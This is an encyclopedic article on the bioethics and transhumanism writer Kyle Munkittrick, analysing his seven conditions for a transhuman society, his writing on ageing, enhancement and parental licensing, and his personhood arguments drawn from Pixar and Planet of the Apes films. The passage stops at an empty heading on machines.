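# Kyle Munkittrick: career and writing on bioethics and transhumanism

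## Education, blogs and published roles

Kyle Munkittrick is a writer on bioethics and transhumanism whose best documented work dates from 2011 and 2012. He earned a master's degree at New York University and directed a programme at the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank. He also kept a blog called Pop Bioethics and wrote for Science Not Fiction, a group blog at Discover magazine. He wrote about how technology might affect human bodies, minds and lifespans, often by discussing films and video games.

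Bioethics is the study of the moral questions that medicine and the life sciences raise, such as consent to treatment or end-of-life care. By the time Munkittrick was a graduate student, the field had also taken up technologies that did not yet exist. Schick (2014), in *Lessons for the Future?*, a philosophy dissertation, describes more than a decade of growing attention to techniques for choosing future children's genes or enhancing people already alive. In this literature, human enhancement means using drugs, genes, implants or devices to raise abilities above the normal human range, rather than to treat illness. Modafinil, for example, is a treatment when doctors prescribe it to keep people with narcolepsy awake, and an enhancement when a healthy person takes it to work through the night.

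Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to go beyond present human limits of body, mind and lifespan. In *Transhumanism*, an encyclopedia entry, the anthropologist Farman (2022) identifies its core as the claim that the mind reduces to its biochemistry, and beneath that to information. Munkittrick's version is more political. *When Will We Be Transhuman?* (Munkittrick, 2011) described the movement as arguing for "ageless bodies, transcendent experiences, and extraordinary minds", and added that the technology would not be enough without social and political change. Little in that essay depends on the mind being information, so a reader could reject the theory Farman describes and still accept most of what Munkittrick wanted.

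Personhood is the moral or legal status of a being with rights. Munkittrick tied it to mental traits such as sentience, self-awareness and language use rather than to species, so some animals and, in principle, machines can be persons. Human exceptionalism, the opposing view, holds that all humans have special and equal moral worth because they are human.

### Graduate study and Pop Transhumanism

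The only evidence for Munkittrick's education is an author note beneath IEET's July 2011 reprint of his *When Will We Be Transhuman?* (2011). IEET described him there as a recent graduate of New York University with a master's in bioethics and critical theory. Critical theory is a tradition of social thought that examines how power and history shape ideas people take for granted. No source documents the years of the degree, a thesis, or his undergraduate subject.

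The New Atlantis, a journal of technology and society, ran a blog called Futurisms to argue against transhumanism. One of the blog's writers gave Munkittrick's chosen areas of study as feminism, science studies (the study of science as a social activity) and critical theory. The post is undated, but it cannot be much older than October 2009, when Futurisms was new, according to *critiquing the project to reengineer humanity* (2009), a notice recommending the blog in the religious magazine First Things.

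At the time, Munkittrick was writing on a blog called Pop Transhumanism. Its name is similar enough to Pop Bioethics to suggest that he renamed one blog, but no source confirms this or gives a start date for either.

The Futurisms post is probably the earliest trace of his arguments, and it gives them in an opponent's summary. The Futurisms writer had put up a picture of the actress Audrey Hepburn to see whether it would start a debate about human excellence. Munkittrick answered with four points:

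- Ideas of goodness change over time.
- Those ideas have mostly concerned intelligent, rational adults, and transhumanism merely pushes out the limits of the same traits, as history was already doing.
- People would disagree about what made Hepburn good (her beauty, her kindness, her acting, her clothes), and once they had settled on one quality they would start arguing about who had more of it.
- Futurisms favoured one late twentieth-century version of humanism and was "willfully ignorant" in doing so.

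The Futurisms writer conceded the first point but called it trivial unless one also believes that moral ideas are only products of their period. The writer replied to the second that Munkittrick had simplified the history of ethics, so a transhumanism built on this history would inherit the simplification. The writer answered the fourth mildly, saying that modern humanists and transhumanists could both learn a good deal from Plato, Montaigne and Thomas More.

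The argument was most heated over Hepburn. The writer suspected that Munkittrick had asked what made her good without wanting to know, and offered two reasons why a transhumanist might not care. First, growing human power would soon make present forms of excellence obsolete. Second, if ideas about excellence are only opinions conditioned by history, the same power could reshape them too.

The writer called this speculation, and it fits Munkittrick's later work badly. *When Will We Be Transhuman?* is full of judgements about better and worse. Munkittrick opened it with the hope that laws and inventions would move the species "towards a better existence", and later complained that children deserve better than parents who had them by accident and then neglect them. Someone who thought such questions had no answers would hardly write that way. The second of his four points is easier to criticise.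 If transhumanism extends the traits that rational adults already prize, an opponent can fairly ask why those traits deserve extending and others do not, and the point as summarised does not answer this.

A reader then objected in the comments that transhumanism obviously owes something to secular humanism. The Futurisms writer conceded that it might be a kind of humanism, but called it a peculiar one because its supporters so often show little interest in what it means to be human.

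### Science Not Fiction

A second post on The New Atlantis' Futurisms blog, *Setting the Record Straight*, introduced Munkittrick as a transhumanist blogger "with whom we have tussled before" and said he now had a "newish perch". This may well have been Science Not Fiction, though the post is undated and the start of his work for Discover is undocumented.

Discover, an American popular science magazine, playfully presented the blog's contributors as scientists and technologists from the future who had travelled back to reveal what was coming. The sidebar beside Discover's *The Most Dangerous Idea in the World* lists two of them. Malcolm MacIver covered artificial intelligence and robotics. He was a bioengineer at Northwestern University who studied the neural and mechanical basis of animal intelligence and advised science fiction productions such as *Tron: Legacy*. Munkittrick, whom Discover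 listed as a programme director at IEET, covered transhumanism. Although artificial intelligence was formally MacIver's subject, Munkittrick also wrote about it, both as a tool that people might come to rely on and as a possible holder of rights.

Munkittrick wrote a lot for *Discover* magazine. His author page there, *Content by Kyle Munkittrick*, has seven screens of titles, with twelve on the first. If the other full screens also have twelve, the total is between 73 and 84.

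Even that first screen of twelve pieces covers a wide range of subjects. Two pieces are about ageing, including "Aging Is Our Enemy; Death Is Our Ally". Others discuss touchscreens, exoskeletons, brain implants and the future of sexual orientation (which Discover filed under "Planet Earth"). "Occupy the Future" calls for a politics and culture of science. Two pieces concern *Rise of the Planet of the Apes*, one is on Captain America, and at least two are on the video game *Deus Ex: Human Revolution*, including one about its lead writer, Mary DeMarle. Discover put seven of the twelve under "Mind" and only three under "Technology", which fairly reflects his interests. "We Must Care for the Minds We Create", for example, is about what people would owe to an enhanced ape, not the laboratory methods.

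The list has no dates, but the titles also suggest when the posts were written. The Captain America film, the Apes film and the *Deus Ex* game all came out in July and August 2011, and "Occupy the Future" echoes the Occupy movement, which began that September. *When Will We Be Transhuman?*, from mid-July, is not among the twelve titles. So the list probably runs from newest to oldest, the first screen covers the second half of 2011 and perhaps a little beyond, and sixty or more posts came before it. If that is right, Munkittrick had been a regular contributor for some time before the summer 2011 essays.

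### The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies

The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the bioethicist James Hughes founded IEET in the United States in 2004 as a non-profit think tank. Its stated purpose is to spread ideas about how new technology can help the citizens of democracies flourish and become freer and happier. IEET describes its outlook as technoprogressive, which roughly means welcoming new technology provided that public policy spreads the benefits and reduces the risks. Bostrom had already founded the World Transhumanist Association, later Humanity Plus, with the philosopher David Pearce in 1998. It has similar aims but leans more towards activism and less towards academic work than IEET. IEET's fellows held a variety of views, and some did not call themselves transhumanists, so holding a position there is weak evidence of a person's opinions. Munkittrick's essays are much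 better evidence of his.

His programme, "Envisioning the Future", was one of four that IEET started in 2006. The others dealt with threats to civilisation, the extension of human rights, and longer and healthier lives. "Envisioning the Future" was to collect images, favourable or hostile, of posthumans (descendants of humanity altered beyond present human limits) and non-human intelligence from science fiction and popular culture. It was also to work out with critics, artists, writers and filmmakers what people could learn from these images.

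That comes close to describing Munkittrick's posts for Discover, which makes his appointment easy to understand. No source shows when he started or left, whether IEET paid him, or what the programme produced under his direction.

Munkittrick's essay on the seven conditions for a transhuman society best shows how his three outlets were connected. A reader had asked Tyler Cowen, an economist who writes the blog Marginal Revolution, what would have to happen before transhumanism counted as achieved. Munkittrick first replied with a short list of signs, then expanded it for Science Not Fiction, which had a general science audience. The essay appeared there on 16 July 2011, with a closing line that directed readers to Pop Bioethics, his personal blog. Five days later IEET reprinted it for readers who already followed transhumanism, credited Science Not Fiction, and added the note about his degree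 and his programme.

The IEET reprint drew a different sort of reader. Munkittrick had argued that the precise technology hardly mattered and that people should watch how others lived, but one commenter posted a list of technologies for every transhumanist to watch, starting with aerogels and optoelectronics. Another asked whether people with unequal mental abilities should have unequal rights, and Munkittrick answered in the thread more bluntly than he had in the essay. The reprint is therefore worth reading alongside the original for his views on personhood.

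IEET has since dropped its 2006 programmes. It now works with the Applied Ethics Center at the University of Massachusetts Boston, and its *Research Programs* traces the current research to a postdoctoral fellowship on the future of work that ran from 2021 to 2023. One of its research fellows, Joe Chapa, writes on the ethics of drone warfare.

Munkittrick's last documented work is a 2012 essay on the *Mass Effect* video games. No source links any later job or writing, including writing on artificial intelligence, to the Munkittrick who wrote Pop Bioethics.

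## Seven conditions for a transhuman society

Two years before the Discover essay, Munkittrick sent Tyler Cowen a short answer to the question of when transhumanism will have arrived. Cowen printed it in Marginal Revolution's *What is transhumanism?* (2009). Munkittrick called transhumanism a political philosophy, comparable to feminism or libertarianism. Its specific goals were longer lives, true artificial intelligence and animal uplift (making animals more intelligent), and its broader ones included an end to suffering. He then offered three signs of success, each with something concrete to watch for:

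- Medical modifications that permanently alter or replace a function of the body become common. He had in mind laser eye surgery, internal defibrillators and prosthetic limbs. The landmark would be a runner on prosthetic blades winning a medal at the ordinary Olympics.
- People stop making a virtue of ageing and treat it as a disease, so that "aging well" sounds as strange as having cancer well. A generation that could expect to live to 150 would be a good sign.
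- The system of rights becomes flexible enough to take in sentient non-humans. His test case was an intelligent alien race.

Cowen was unconvinced. He worried more that people would fail at "humanism", by which he meant treating each other decently. He also suspected that transhumanism could hide human vulnerability behind a false sense of control. He would have preferred a transhumanism that made people painfully aware of their vulnerability and kinder as a result.

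In his July 2011 essay, Munkittrick kept the three signs, dropped the landmarks and expanded the list to seven conditions. He now judged technologies by how they change people's idea of a "normal" human. He wrote that the washing machine and the mobile phone had changed how people live, but that flying cars would not.

| Condition | What he had in mind | His test |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prosthetics are preferred | Artificial limbs, organs, eyes and ears at least as good as natural ones | People choose amputation; prosthetics users match or beat other athletes; the word "disabled" sounds out of date |
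| 2. Better brains | Drugs first, then genetic engineering or brain implants | The average person takes an over-the-counter stimulant at least as strong as modafinil with the morning coffee |
| 3. Artificial assistance | AI and augmented reality (computer images laid over what a person sees) in everyday life | Society expects most people to have an AI adviser that instructs them through implants |
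| 4. Amazing average age | Slower ageing and more years of health | The average expected lifespan passes 120 |
| 5. Responsible reproduction | Better contraception, deliberate pregnancies, genetic screening, eventually artificial wombs | Births worldwide settle at replacement rates; people prefer assisted conception; good child-rearing counts for more than biological parenthood |
| 6. My body, my choice | A legal right to decide about drugs, abortion, assisted suicide, gender reassignment and bodily modification | The law protects bodily freedom as firmly as free speech |
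| 7. Persons, not people | Rights that depend on degrees of personhood | Grey parrots, gorillas and dolphins have the same rights as a human toddler |

### Necessary, sufficient and nearly met

Munkittrick wrote that each condition is necessary and that only the seven together are sufficient. A society whose members live for two centuries, replace their limbs at will and share legal rights with gorillas would therefore not be transhuman if they still conceived most of their children by having sex, because it would fail condition five. He gave no argument for excluding such a society, and it is hard to think of one.

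Part of the problem is that Munkittrick used "indicators" and "conditions" interchangeably. Indicators are evidence, and several can make a good case even when one is missing, whereas a necessary condition is part of the definition. Indicators are enough for his stated purpose, which was to tell whether society is moving towards or away from a transhuman future.

He also gave a general rule that a condition is met when at least a few of the people one deals with on a given day use the technology. The rule works for prosthetics and stimulants but not for lifespan, because a few neighbours aged 125 would satisfy it while barely raising the average. The longest documented human life is 122 years, so the average would have to come close to the present record. The rule also doesn't fit conditions six and seven, which concern laws rather than technologies people use.

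The choice between the rule and the individual tests greatly affects whether a condition counts as met. Munkittrick counted cochlear implants, which let deaf people hear by stimulating the auditory nerve, under condition one. Under the rule, a person who works in a hospital or a large school may well meet a few people with some kind of implant every day, and could already consider the condition met. Nobody could yet say the same under the stricter test, in which healthy people replace their natural limbs with better ones.

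He declined to predict how or when any of the conditions would be met, but "if forced to guess", he estimated that all seven would take two centuries, with AI assistance and long life the furthest off.

### The adviser at the cocktail party

Munkittrick illustrated the third condition with the example of a party. An AI in a guest's "cyberbrain" analyses every face and works out who is worth talking to. It highlights those people through the guest's eye implants and supplies a file on each one's interests and personality. He expected the same kind of help with grilling a steak or transplanting a heart. His models were Jarvis in *Iron Man* and Daedalus in *Deus Ex*, AIs that act as both sidekick and second mind to the hero.

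The scene combines an AI that gives advice, a display that lays the advice over the room, and implants that carry it to the brain. By late 2026 people already routinely ask AI assistants how to cook a steak, word a difficult email or make sense of a blood test. Under the rule about meeting a few users a day, everyday AI advice qualified within about fifteen years of the essay, although Munkittrick had placed it near the end of a two-century span.

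The rest of the scene is still fiction. Nobody reads files on fellow guests through optic implants. People mostly get their advice from a phone or computer and have to stop what they are doing to ask for it.

Whether condition three is close to being met therefore depends on how much the implants matter. Munkittrick's test includes them, but he had said a few paragraphs earlier that the precise technology was unimportant, and on that principle a phone should do as well. One reason to keep the implants is that an adviser that speaks up unasked during a conversation, without anyone else noticing, would change how people deal with each other far more than a chatbot does. But then the test should be for constant, private advice, which good glasses and an earpiece might provide without surgery.

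Munkittrick distrusted confident dates for this kind of hardware. A month after the essay, in *Is The Era of Neuroprosthetic Augmentation Really Just 20 Years Away?* (2011), he wrote that "twenty years away" is the point at which nobody can really extrapolate. He was interviewing Will Rosellini, who ran MicroTransponder, which was developing nerve-stimulation implants, and had advised the makers of a new *Deus Ex* game set in 2027. Rosellini reasoned that most implantable devices for the nervous system take ten years to reach the market, so twenty years allows one step beyond what is already in development.

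That calculation covers the time a device needs once somebody has a working design, so it gives little indication of how long the design will take. When Munkittrick asked for a conservative estimate of the years remaining before retinal displays and mind-computer interfaces, Rosellini described the history of the field since the 1870s and gave no number. He also acknowledged that no implant could yet restore full function to a diseased nervous system. With 2027 weeks away, Munkittrick's skepticism looks justified. His mistake in the essay was to tie the AI to the implants, which made the date for both depend on the slower technology.

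### Prosthetics and exoskeletons

Munkittrick called voluntary amputation a "fairly accurate" test for the first condition, but later surgical cases show that it needs tightening, because people also choose to replace hands that no longer work. Scientific American's *Disabled Hands Successfully Replaced with Bionic Prosthetics* describes a team in Vienna that fitted bionic hands to 16 people, all of whom chose amputation after nerve damage had taken away control and feeling in their hands. Popular Science's *Patient Elects to Have Hand Amputated* covers two early patients of the Viennese surgeon, Aszmann, including a 24-year-old who had lost the use of a hand through electrocution. Some of Aszmann's colleagues objected that surgeons should try harder to repair the original hand, and he replied that this could mean years of pointless operations.

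These patients preferred a working artificial hand to a useless natural one. Munkittrick's stronger wording, in which a person seriously considers having a "birth-given hand lopped off", works as the test he intended only if the hand is healthy. Wesley J. Smith, a lawyer and opponent of transhumanism, feared that doctors would remove healthy limbs, first from people with a mental illness that makes them want amputation and then from anybody, and thought this would end medicine's duty to do no harm. The Vienna cases complicate his objection because the argument there was about which treatment harmed the patient least.

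The Olympic landmark from 2009 came closer in 2012, when the South African sprinter Oscar Pistorius ran on carbon-fibre blades at the London Games, though he won no medal.

Munkittrick's most detailed forecast about artificial bodies concerns exoskeletons, powered frames worn over the body that require no amputation. In *Exoskeletons Will Be the Eyeglasses of the 21st Century* (2011), he argued that they would spread as glasses had. Glasses began as a luxury, became common as more work required good eyesight, and then became so fashionable that people with perfect vision wear frames without lenses. The first users of exoskeletons would be people who cannot walk. An ageing population would add many more, followed by soldiers, labourers and hikers, and eventually anyone who wanted to run a marathon for the price of a computer.

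He acknowledged how far there was to go. Robert Woo, one of the first people to test the Ekso, a new leg exoskeleton, could shuffle a short distance on crutches while a therapist worked the controls. Munkittrick called the video of Woo "simultaneously amazing and depressing". But he thought that in less than a decade people would shop for cybernetic designs as they do for glasses. He also looked forward to the 2014 football World Cup, where the neurophysiologist Miguel Nicolelis hoped that a Brazilian teenager with quadriplegia would walk out and take the opening kick.

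Dale (2014) reported that a kick did take place. Juliano Pinto, a man with paralysed legs, tapped the ball while wearing an exoskeleton that he controlled with his thoughts. Sensors picked up his brainwaves, and he had to learn to think in a way that the system could interpret. This was a real achievement, but Nicolelis had described something more ambitious, a full-body suit connected to the parts of the brain that handle movement and touch.

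Munkittrick's shopping forecast was too early, although the deadline in his title is 2100. In January 2026, Esquire Singapore's *Are Exoskeletons Finally Here For Everyone?* named brands such as Hypershell and Arc'teryx that sell robotic walking aids, but its headline was still a question. His predicted order of users has held up better than his date, since hikers and people who lift heavy loads are now among the obvious customers.

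### Fighting ageing and accepting death

Two other posts for Discover show that Munkittrick wanted something other than to live as long as possible, although condition four sounds like a wish for that. The posts appear to date from the autumn of 2011 or soon after, based on their places in Discover's list.

The earlier one, Discover's *What Would Humanity Be Like Without Aging?*, reviews Drew Magary's novel *The Postmortal*, in which a cure stops people ageing but leaves them open to accidents and disease, and society falls apart. Munkittrick took Magary to be arguing that a guaranteed natural death gives life its meaning. He agreed that limits matter, but pointed out that Magary's characters are still mortal and die in large numbers. Munkittrick wrote that his own life gets its meaning from knowing that he will die, not from knowing that he will die at 98.

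Magary also has people stop maturing when their bodies stop changing. One character, frozen at 18, learns nothing from her extra decades except cynicism. Munkittrick answered that people settle down or have crises because of the lives they lead, not because of their age. This is plausible, but he supported it mainly with two elderly wizards from *Harry Potter*, and it is partly a question for psychologists. People who expect to stay 29 for centuries might well put off choices that approaching old age now forces on them.

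In Discover's *Aging Is Our Enemy; Death Is Our Ally*, Munkittrick illustrated the distinction by comparing two lives. The first lasts 85 years: 20 growing up, 10 in one's prime, 35 in slow decline and 20 in poor old age. The second lasts 75 years: 20 growing up, 45 in one's prime, 5 in decline and 5 in poor old age. He would "happily give up a decade" to have the second.

Most people would make the same choice, though he tilted it by ending the ordinary prime of life at 30. More awkwardly, the life he preferred fails his own fourth condition. A society in which everyone had 45 prime years and died at 75 would fall far short of an average of 120. He mentioned health when he described that condition, but his test is based only on length of life. A measure of healthy years would have fitted his argument better.

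He conceded that anti-ageing medicine would probably lengthen the bad years as well as the good. His remedy was to refuse futile treatment and allow euthanasia, and he cited the doctor Ken Murray's account of how physicians often decline the aggressive care they give patients. The fourth condition therefore depends on the sixth, which includes a right to assisted suicide. His remedy also partly answers Cowen, since a person who plans for death is not denying human vulnerability.

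Munkittrick's argument works less well against Smith's objection to long life. Smith compared society to a pond that needs fresh water, and thought it would stagnate without generational change. Munkittrick acknowledged the same fear and said that accepting death would remove it. But he was thinking of the deaths of people whose lives have become a burden. If medicine keeps people youthful for centuries, few would have that reason to die, and the old would stay in their jobs.

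### Cognitive and moral enhancement

The second condition may be the nearest to completion, because modafinil already exists and the test needs no new science. The test requires that modafinil, or something as strong, be sold without a prescription and that the public take it as casually as coffee. Allowing its sale is a legal matter, so that requirement belongs partly to condition six. Munkittrick thought widespread use would show that people no longer regarded enhanced intelligence as "cheating". Widespread use does not necessarily show this, because people can do what their rivals do and resent it, as athletes sometimes do with doping.

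Smith asked who would be the guinea pigs for brain enhancement, and said that cleverer people would not be better people. He wrote that what the world needs is love, and that technology does not supply it. In his second reply, he said that transhumanists never seem to want to improve the ability to love.

Munkittrick had praised something close to it. In *Captain America Gets Enhancement Right* (2011), published a week after the essay, he admired the film because the scientist Erskine sets out to make better people and succeeds. Comic-book heroes usually get their powers through accident or arrogance, but Steve Rogers chooses the procedure in order to protect others. The serum magnifies character as well as muscle, so that "good becomes great" and bad becomes worse. Munkittrick valued beneficence, altruism and humility in Rogers, and noted with approval that Rogers' improved judgement leads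 him to disobey orders.

That is a fairly definite picture of human excellence, though The New Atlantis had accused Munkittrick of having little interest in the subject. But Smith is still partly right, because none of the seven conditions is about whether people have become kinder.

The film also gives poor support to condition six. Erskine's procedure goes well because he picks his subject carefully. The Red Skull, the villain, also takes the serum, and it magnifies his lust for power. Under a law that left enhancement to "one's own discretion", a future Red Skull would have the same right to the serum as Rogers. Munkittrick did not discuss who should choose the recipients. He did worry about consent. Discover's *Captain America, Voluntary Amputation, and Rogue Scientists* introduces a recorded conversation in which he and the journalist Maggie Koerth-Baker asked whether Rogers had really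 consented. The film changed his mind by showing Rogers as determined and clear-headed. But to give informed consent, a volunteer must also understand the risks, and nobody knows much about the risks of a serum that hardly anyone has taken.

### Parental licensing and the power of the state

Smith, a senior fellow at the Discovery Institute's Center on Human Exceptionalism, wrote both replies for the Center for Bioethics and Culture in the summer of 2011. In the first, he went through the conditions in order and called the sixth "social anarchy". He predicted that so much freedom would end in uniformity, as society came to despise anyone it considered inferior. On condition five, he quoted Munkittrick's sentence about licensing parents accurately and added only "Hello Huxley!", a reference to the author of *Brave New World*.

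In the second reply, Smith focused on reproduction. He argued that transhumanism was eugenic and that "our future transhumanist masters" would require people to get a licence before having a child. He called state control over "human manufacturing" one of the movement's core goals.

Munkittrick wrote only that licensing "may be part of the process", while more liberal laws on adoption and surrogate pregnancy "certainly will be". Smith quoted those words in his first reply, but in his second he presented licensing as a requirement. He also brought in cloning and the uploading of minds into computers, neither of which Munkittrick mentioned, and misidentified Munkittrick's "key social indicator" as the wish for a cybernetic hand. The phrase referred to the word "disabled" going out of use.

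The charge of eugenics is harder to dismiss. Munkittrick wanted genetic modification and screening to produce "the child with the best possibility of a good life", which is eugenic in the broad sense of trying to improve births. He did not propose that governments select the traits, but he did not say who would. Condition six doesn't settle the question, because it gives people control over their own genes, not their children's.

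Smith could have made a better case from other sentences on the same page. Munkittrick wrote that those who choose to reproduce "will do so" by assisted means, and that abortion "will be reserved" for rare accidents and threats to the mother's life. The most charitable reading is that these are predictions, because few people would need an abortion if contraception were excellent. If they are rules, they would contradict condition six, which protects abortion without any such limit.

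Licensing is hard to reconcile with any reading of condition six. Munkittrick wanted bodily freedom to be as secure as free speech, and one of the oldest principles of free speech is that nobody should need the state's permission to publish. A licence to conceive would be the same kind of permission. The state would also have to decide what to do about unlicensed pregnancies, and compulsory contraception or abortion would destroy the freedom the condition describes.

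A licence to raise children would fit better than a licence to conceive them. It would leave the parents' bodies alone, and adoption agencies already vet applicants. BioEdge's *Do parents make the best parents?* summarises a similar argument by the academics Daniela Cutas and Lisa Bortolotti, who considered separating reproduction from parenthood. They found it inconsistent to make the child's welfare a criterion for assisted reproduction but not for natural reproduction. Vetting either everyone or no one could remove the inconsistency. Even a licence only to raise children would mean taking newborns from parents who had failed a test, and Munkittrick did not say how that would work.

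His fifth condition might also introduce parental licensing by accident. If nearly everyone conceived through a clinic, and clinics still considered the welfare of the future child, then clinics would decide who could become a parent, even if no new law were passed. Munkittrick could have avoided this by including a right to assisted conception for every adult.

Esra Kartal Soysal raises the opposite concern, objecting that transhumanism promises individuals unlimited reproductive freedom and undermines established principles of medical ethics. Smith made both complaints in *The Trouble With Transhumanism* (First Things, 2011), writing that the movement promotes anarchy but "would soon turn authoritarian", as he thought utopian movements do once they have power. His example was parent licences, which Munkittrick had only called possible, so it gives the argument little support.

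Munkittrick had already helped to spread a more careful version of this criticism. Marginal Revolution's *Critique of transhumanism* (2010) quotes a warning that most transhumanists are liberal democrats, but that their faith in human perfectibility and government by reason can also justify "technocratic authoritarianism". Cowen thanked Munkittrick for pointing it out. Eighteen months later, Munkittrick's essay nevertheless raised the idea of licensing parents without proposing any limit on the officials who would issue the licences.

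## Personhood for animals, machines and enhanced humans

The seventh condition, "Persons, not People", would base rights on personhood instead of species. Munkittrick listed eight traits for measuring personhood: sentience, empathy, self-awareness, tool use, problem solving, social behaviour, language use and abstract reasoning. He would apply the same scale to humans, other animals and any alien or artificial mind.

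Munkittrick did not argue for the principle in that essay. The usual argument is that species, like race or sex, is a biological fact that does not by itself show how anyone ought to be treated. In the 2009 answer that Marginal Revolution printed, he had only contrasted the flexible system he wanted with arguing about rights one group at a time, as in the debate over gay marriage.

### The toddler test

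Munkittrick's test was whether parrots, gorillas and dolphins have a toddler's rights, but he did not say which rights he meant. In a 1999 exchange of letters, reprinted in Malik and Singer (2013), *human rights and animal rights*, the philosopher Peter Singer named the rights to life, to liberty and not to be tortured, which supporters of the Great Ape Project were then pressing New Zealand's parliament to give apes. Toddlers have the rights to life and not to be tortured, but they have very little liberty, because adults decide where they live. A gorilla with a toddler's rights could therefore live in a well-run sanctuary but not in a laboratory.

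First Things' *Transhumanists Launch Campaign for Animal Personhood* quotes IEET's announcement, which went further and called for non-human persons to live freely in their natural habitats, with sanctuaries only where that is impossible.

The trait list is harder to apply than the toddler test because Munkittrick gave the traits no weights. It doesn't show whether an animal with much empathy and no tool use ranks above one that uses tools but has little empathy. Other advocates choose different traits. According to Scientific American's *Whales, Dolphins, and Human Rights*, the philosopher Thomas White counts dolphins as persons because they have emotions, distinct personalities and self-control, and treat others with ethical consideration. White's reasons don't include tool use or language. The cognitive scientist Broude asks who gets to decide what personhood entails, and suggests worrying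 less about its definition and more about why animals deserve certain kinds of treatment.

Courts have so far conceded little on personhood. Reason's *Cocaine Hippos, Monkey Copyrights, and a Horse Named Justice* reports that six justices of the Colorado Supreme Court unanimously rejected a habeas corpus petition, which challenges unlawful detention, brought by the Nonhuman Rights Project on behalf of five elderly elephants in a Colorado Springs zoo. The group sought much less than Munkittrick does, since its petition concerned only the liberty of particular animals.

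### The Pixar argument

Munkittrick claimed that society was already moving towards personhood-based rights. He had made his best-known case for this two months earlier, on 14 May 2011, in an essay about the animation studio Pixar. Munkittrick (2011), in *The Hidden Message in Pixar's Films*, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Pixar's worlds contain no magic.
2. Humans live in them, even if only in the background, as in *Finding Nemo*.
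3. At least one main character is an intelligent being who is not human.
4. The films therefore ask the audience to accept the same departure from reality each time, which is that non-humans are sentient.
5. In the "Human as Villain" films, such as *Toy Story* and *A Bug's Life*, the heroes are all non-human and people are mostly a hazard. These stories show personhood developing, as when Buzz Lightyear comes to understand that he is a toy.
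6. In the "Human as Partner" films, such as *WALL-E* and *Up*, a non-human misfit and a human misfit recognise each other as persons. Both their communities condemn them, then give in and benefit.
7. *The Incredibles* has superhuman heroes instead of non-human ones. Society fears and banishes them, and accepts them again because they love and protect one another.
8. Children who grow up with these films learn that being human is not the same as being a person, which prepares them for a coming political struggle over the rights of animals, machines and enhanced people.

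*Ratatouille* fits the scheme well. Remy is a rat who wants to cook. The film has no magic, although Remy's control of the kitchen boy Linguini by pulling his hair comes close. The setting is an ordinary Paris restaurant, subject to health inspections. Remy's ambition separates him from his family and brings him to Linguini, who is also out of place in the kitchen. Munkittrick's moment of recognition comes when Linguini realises that the rat is answering him. Both then suffer for the partnership, as Remy's father disapproves and Linguini loses the respect of the other cooks. Finally, the critic Anton Ego eats Remy's food, is overcome by a memory and meets the chef.

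Munkittrick wrote that partner stories end with the surrender of those who had refused to recognise the non-human. The ending of *Ratatouille* fits this less well, because only a few people change their minds. The inspector closes the restaurant, Ego loses his job, and Remy carries on in a small bistro, with no sign that other Parisians think better of rats. Remy also wins Ego over by being a brilliant cook, whereas rights based on personhood would have to cover his brother Emile, who lacks that talent.

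Munkittrick also left out *Cars*, which has no humans. He called the film "ridiculous and out of character for Pixar" and said that he refused to watch it. But a rule about every Pixar film has to cover *Cars*, which breaks it, and *The Incredibles* also breaks the third rule. Nine of the eleven features Pixar had released by then fit, though *Monsters, Inc.* fits only loosely because most of it takes place in a city of monsters. These exceptions weaken the claim about "every" film more than they weaken the argument, because a world without people, like that of *Cars* or *The Lion King*, has no bearing on how people should treat anyone else.

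Gizmodo's *The hidden posthuman messages in Pixar movies* gives a good reason to think Pixar's talking animals mean something, even though talking animals are common in animation. In *101 Dalmatians* the audience takes talking dogs for granted because the dogs are telling the story. Pixar's non-humans share a world with people and often have to work hard to persuade them that they deserve something like human rights. That is true of Remy in *Ratatouille*, but less true of the fish in *Finding Nemo*, who want to get away from people, or of the toys in *Toy Story*, who go limp whenever a person comes in and drop the pretence only to frighten a boy who tortures them.

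Munkittrick's evidence that the films shape children's moral views was that hundreds of millions of people had seen them. He cited no study of what children came to believe after watching, and a child can love a film rat like Remy without wanting real rats in the house. The Mary Sue's *Pixar Films* called the essay "amazing" and took from it the milder lesson that people should not underestimate animals, robots or each other.

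A film could change every viewer's mind without showing that its moral was right. Pixar also makes the question easy by letting the audience know that Remy thinks and feels, so contempt for him is plainly unjust. People disagree about what, if anything, a real parrot or a piece of software thinks and feels, and Munkittrick passes over that disagreement when he claims that Pixar "has settled the personhood debate".

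### Caesar and the duties of a creator

Munkittrick wrote two posts about the film *Rise of the Planet of the Apes*, whose hero becomes a person through an experiment. Caesar is a chimpanzee who was exposed in the womb to an Alzheimer's drug. The drug's inventor, Will Rodman, raises him at home, and Caesar becomes cleverer than most people. In one post, a preview with interviews that Discover published under the film's title, Munkittrick said he had expected another story about scientists cheating nature and was happy to find one that treats enhancement as a means to freedom.

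Munkittrick (2011) gave his full argument in *Rise of the Apes* on 5 August 2011, when the film opened. He distinguished between whether scientists should attempt something and how they can study it ethically. He thought enhancement had made Caesar more moral, since Caesar repeatedly stops the other apes from killing during the revolt he leads. He put most of the blame on Rodman, who keeps Caesar on a leash, teaches him too little about human society and abandons him to a brutal sanctuary after he attacks a neighbour to defend Rodman's father. "One does not leash a fellow person", Munkittrick wrote, arguing that persons have a right to freedom and may take it if nobody grants it.

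The listed traits determine only what everyone owes a person, but Rodman owes Caesar more than a stranger would because he made Caesar what he is.

Munkittrick was less careful about the other apes. Caesar exposes them to a stronger version of the drug without asking, and they could hardly have understood the question beforehand. Munkittrick called this "a tool of liberation", although two weeks earlier he had worried about whether Captain America gave proper consent. If it was wrong to cage these apes, it was already wrong before the drug made them clever. Singer (2011), in *A Planet for All Apes*, hoped that the same film would help win moral and legal rights for great apes as they are. He noted that Spain's government had still not acted on a 2008 parliamentary resolution supporting such rights.

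The philosopher Michael Hauskeller (2017) objects to uplift itself, arguing in *How to Become a Post-Dog* that making animals more like humans denies them the freedom to live as the kind of creature they are. The film does not test this objection, because Caesar's companions were living in cages. Uplifting a wild gorilla would test it, and in that case the objection is strong, because the gorilla has no need for chess or reading until somebody creates that need.

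James Hughes, who co-founded IEET, hoped that uplifted chimpanzees would force people to accept intelligence rather than humanness as the "ticket to citizenship". The writer in First Things replied that this implies human beings are exceptional, since engineers would first have to make the animals just like them. It does imply that humans have exceptional abilities. But if a chimpanzee with those abilities deserved citizenship, then citizenship would depend on the abilities rather than on being human.

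### Machines on the same scale

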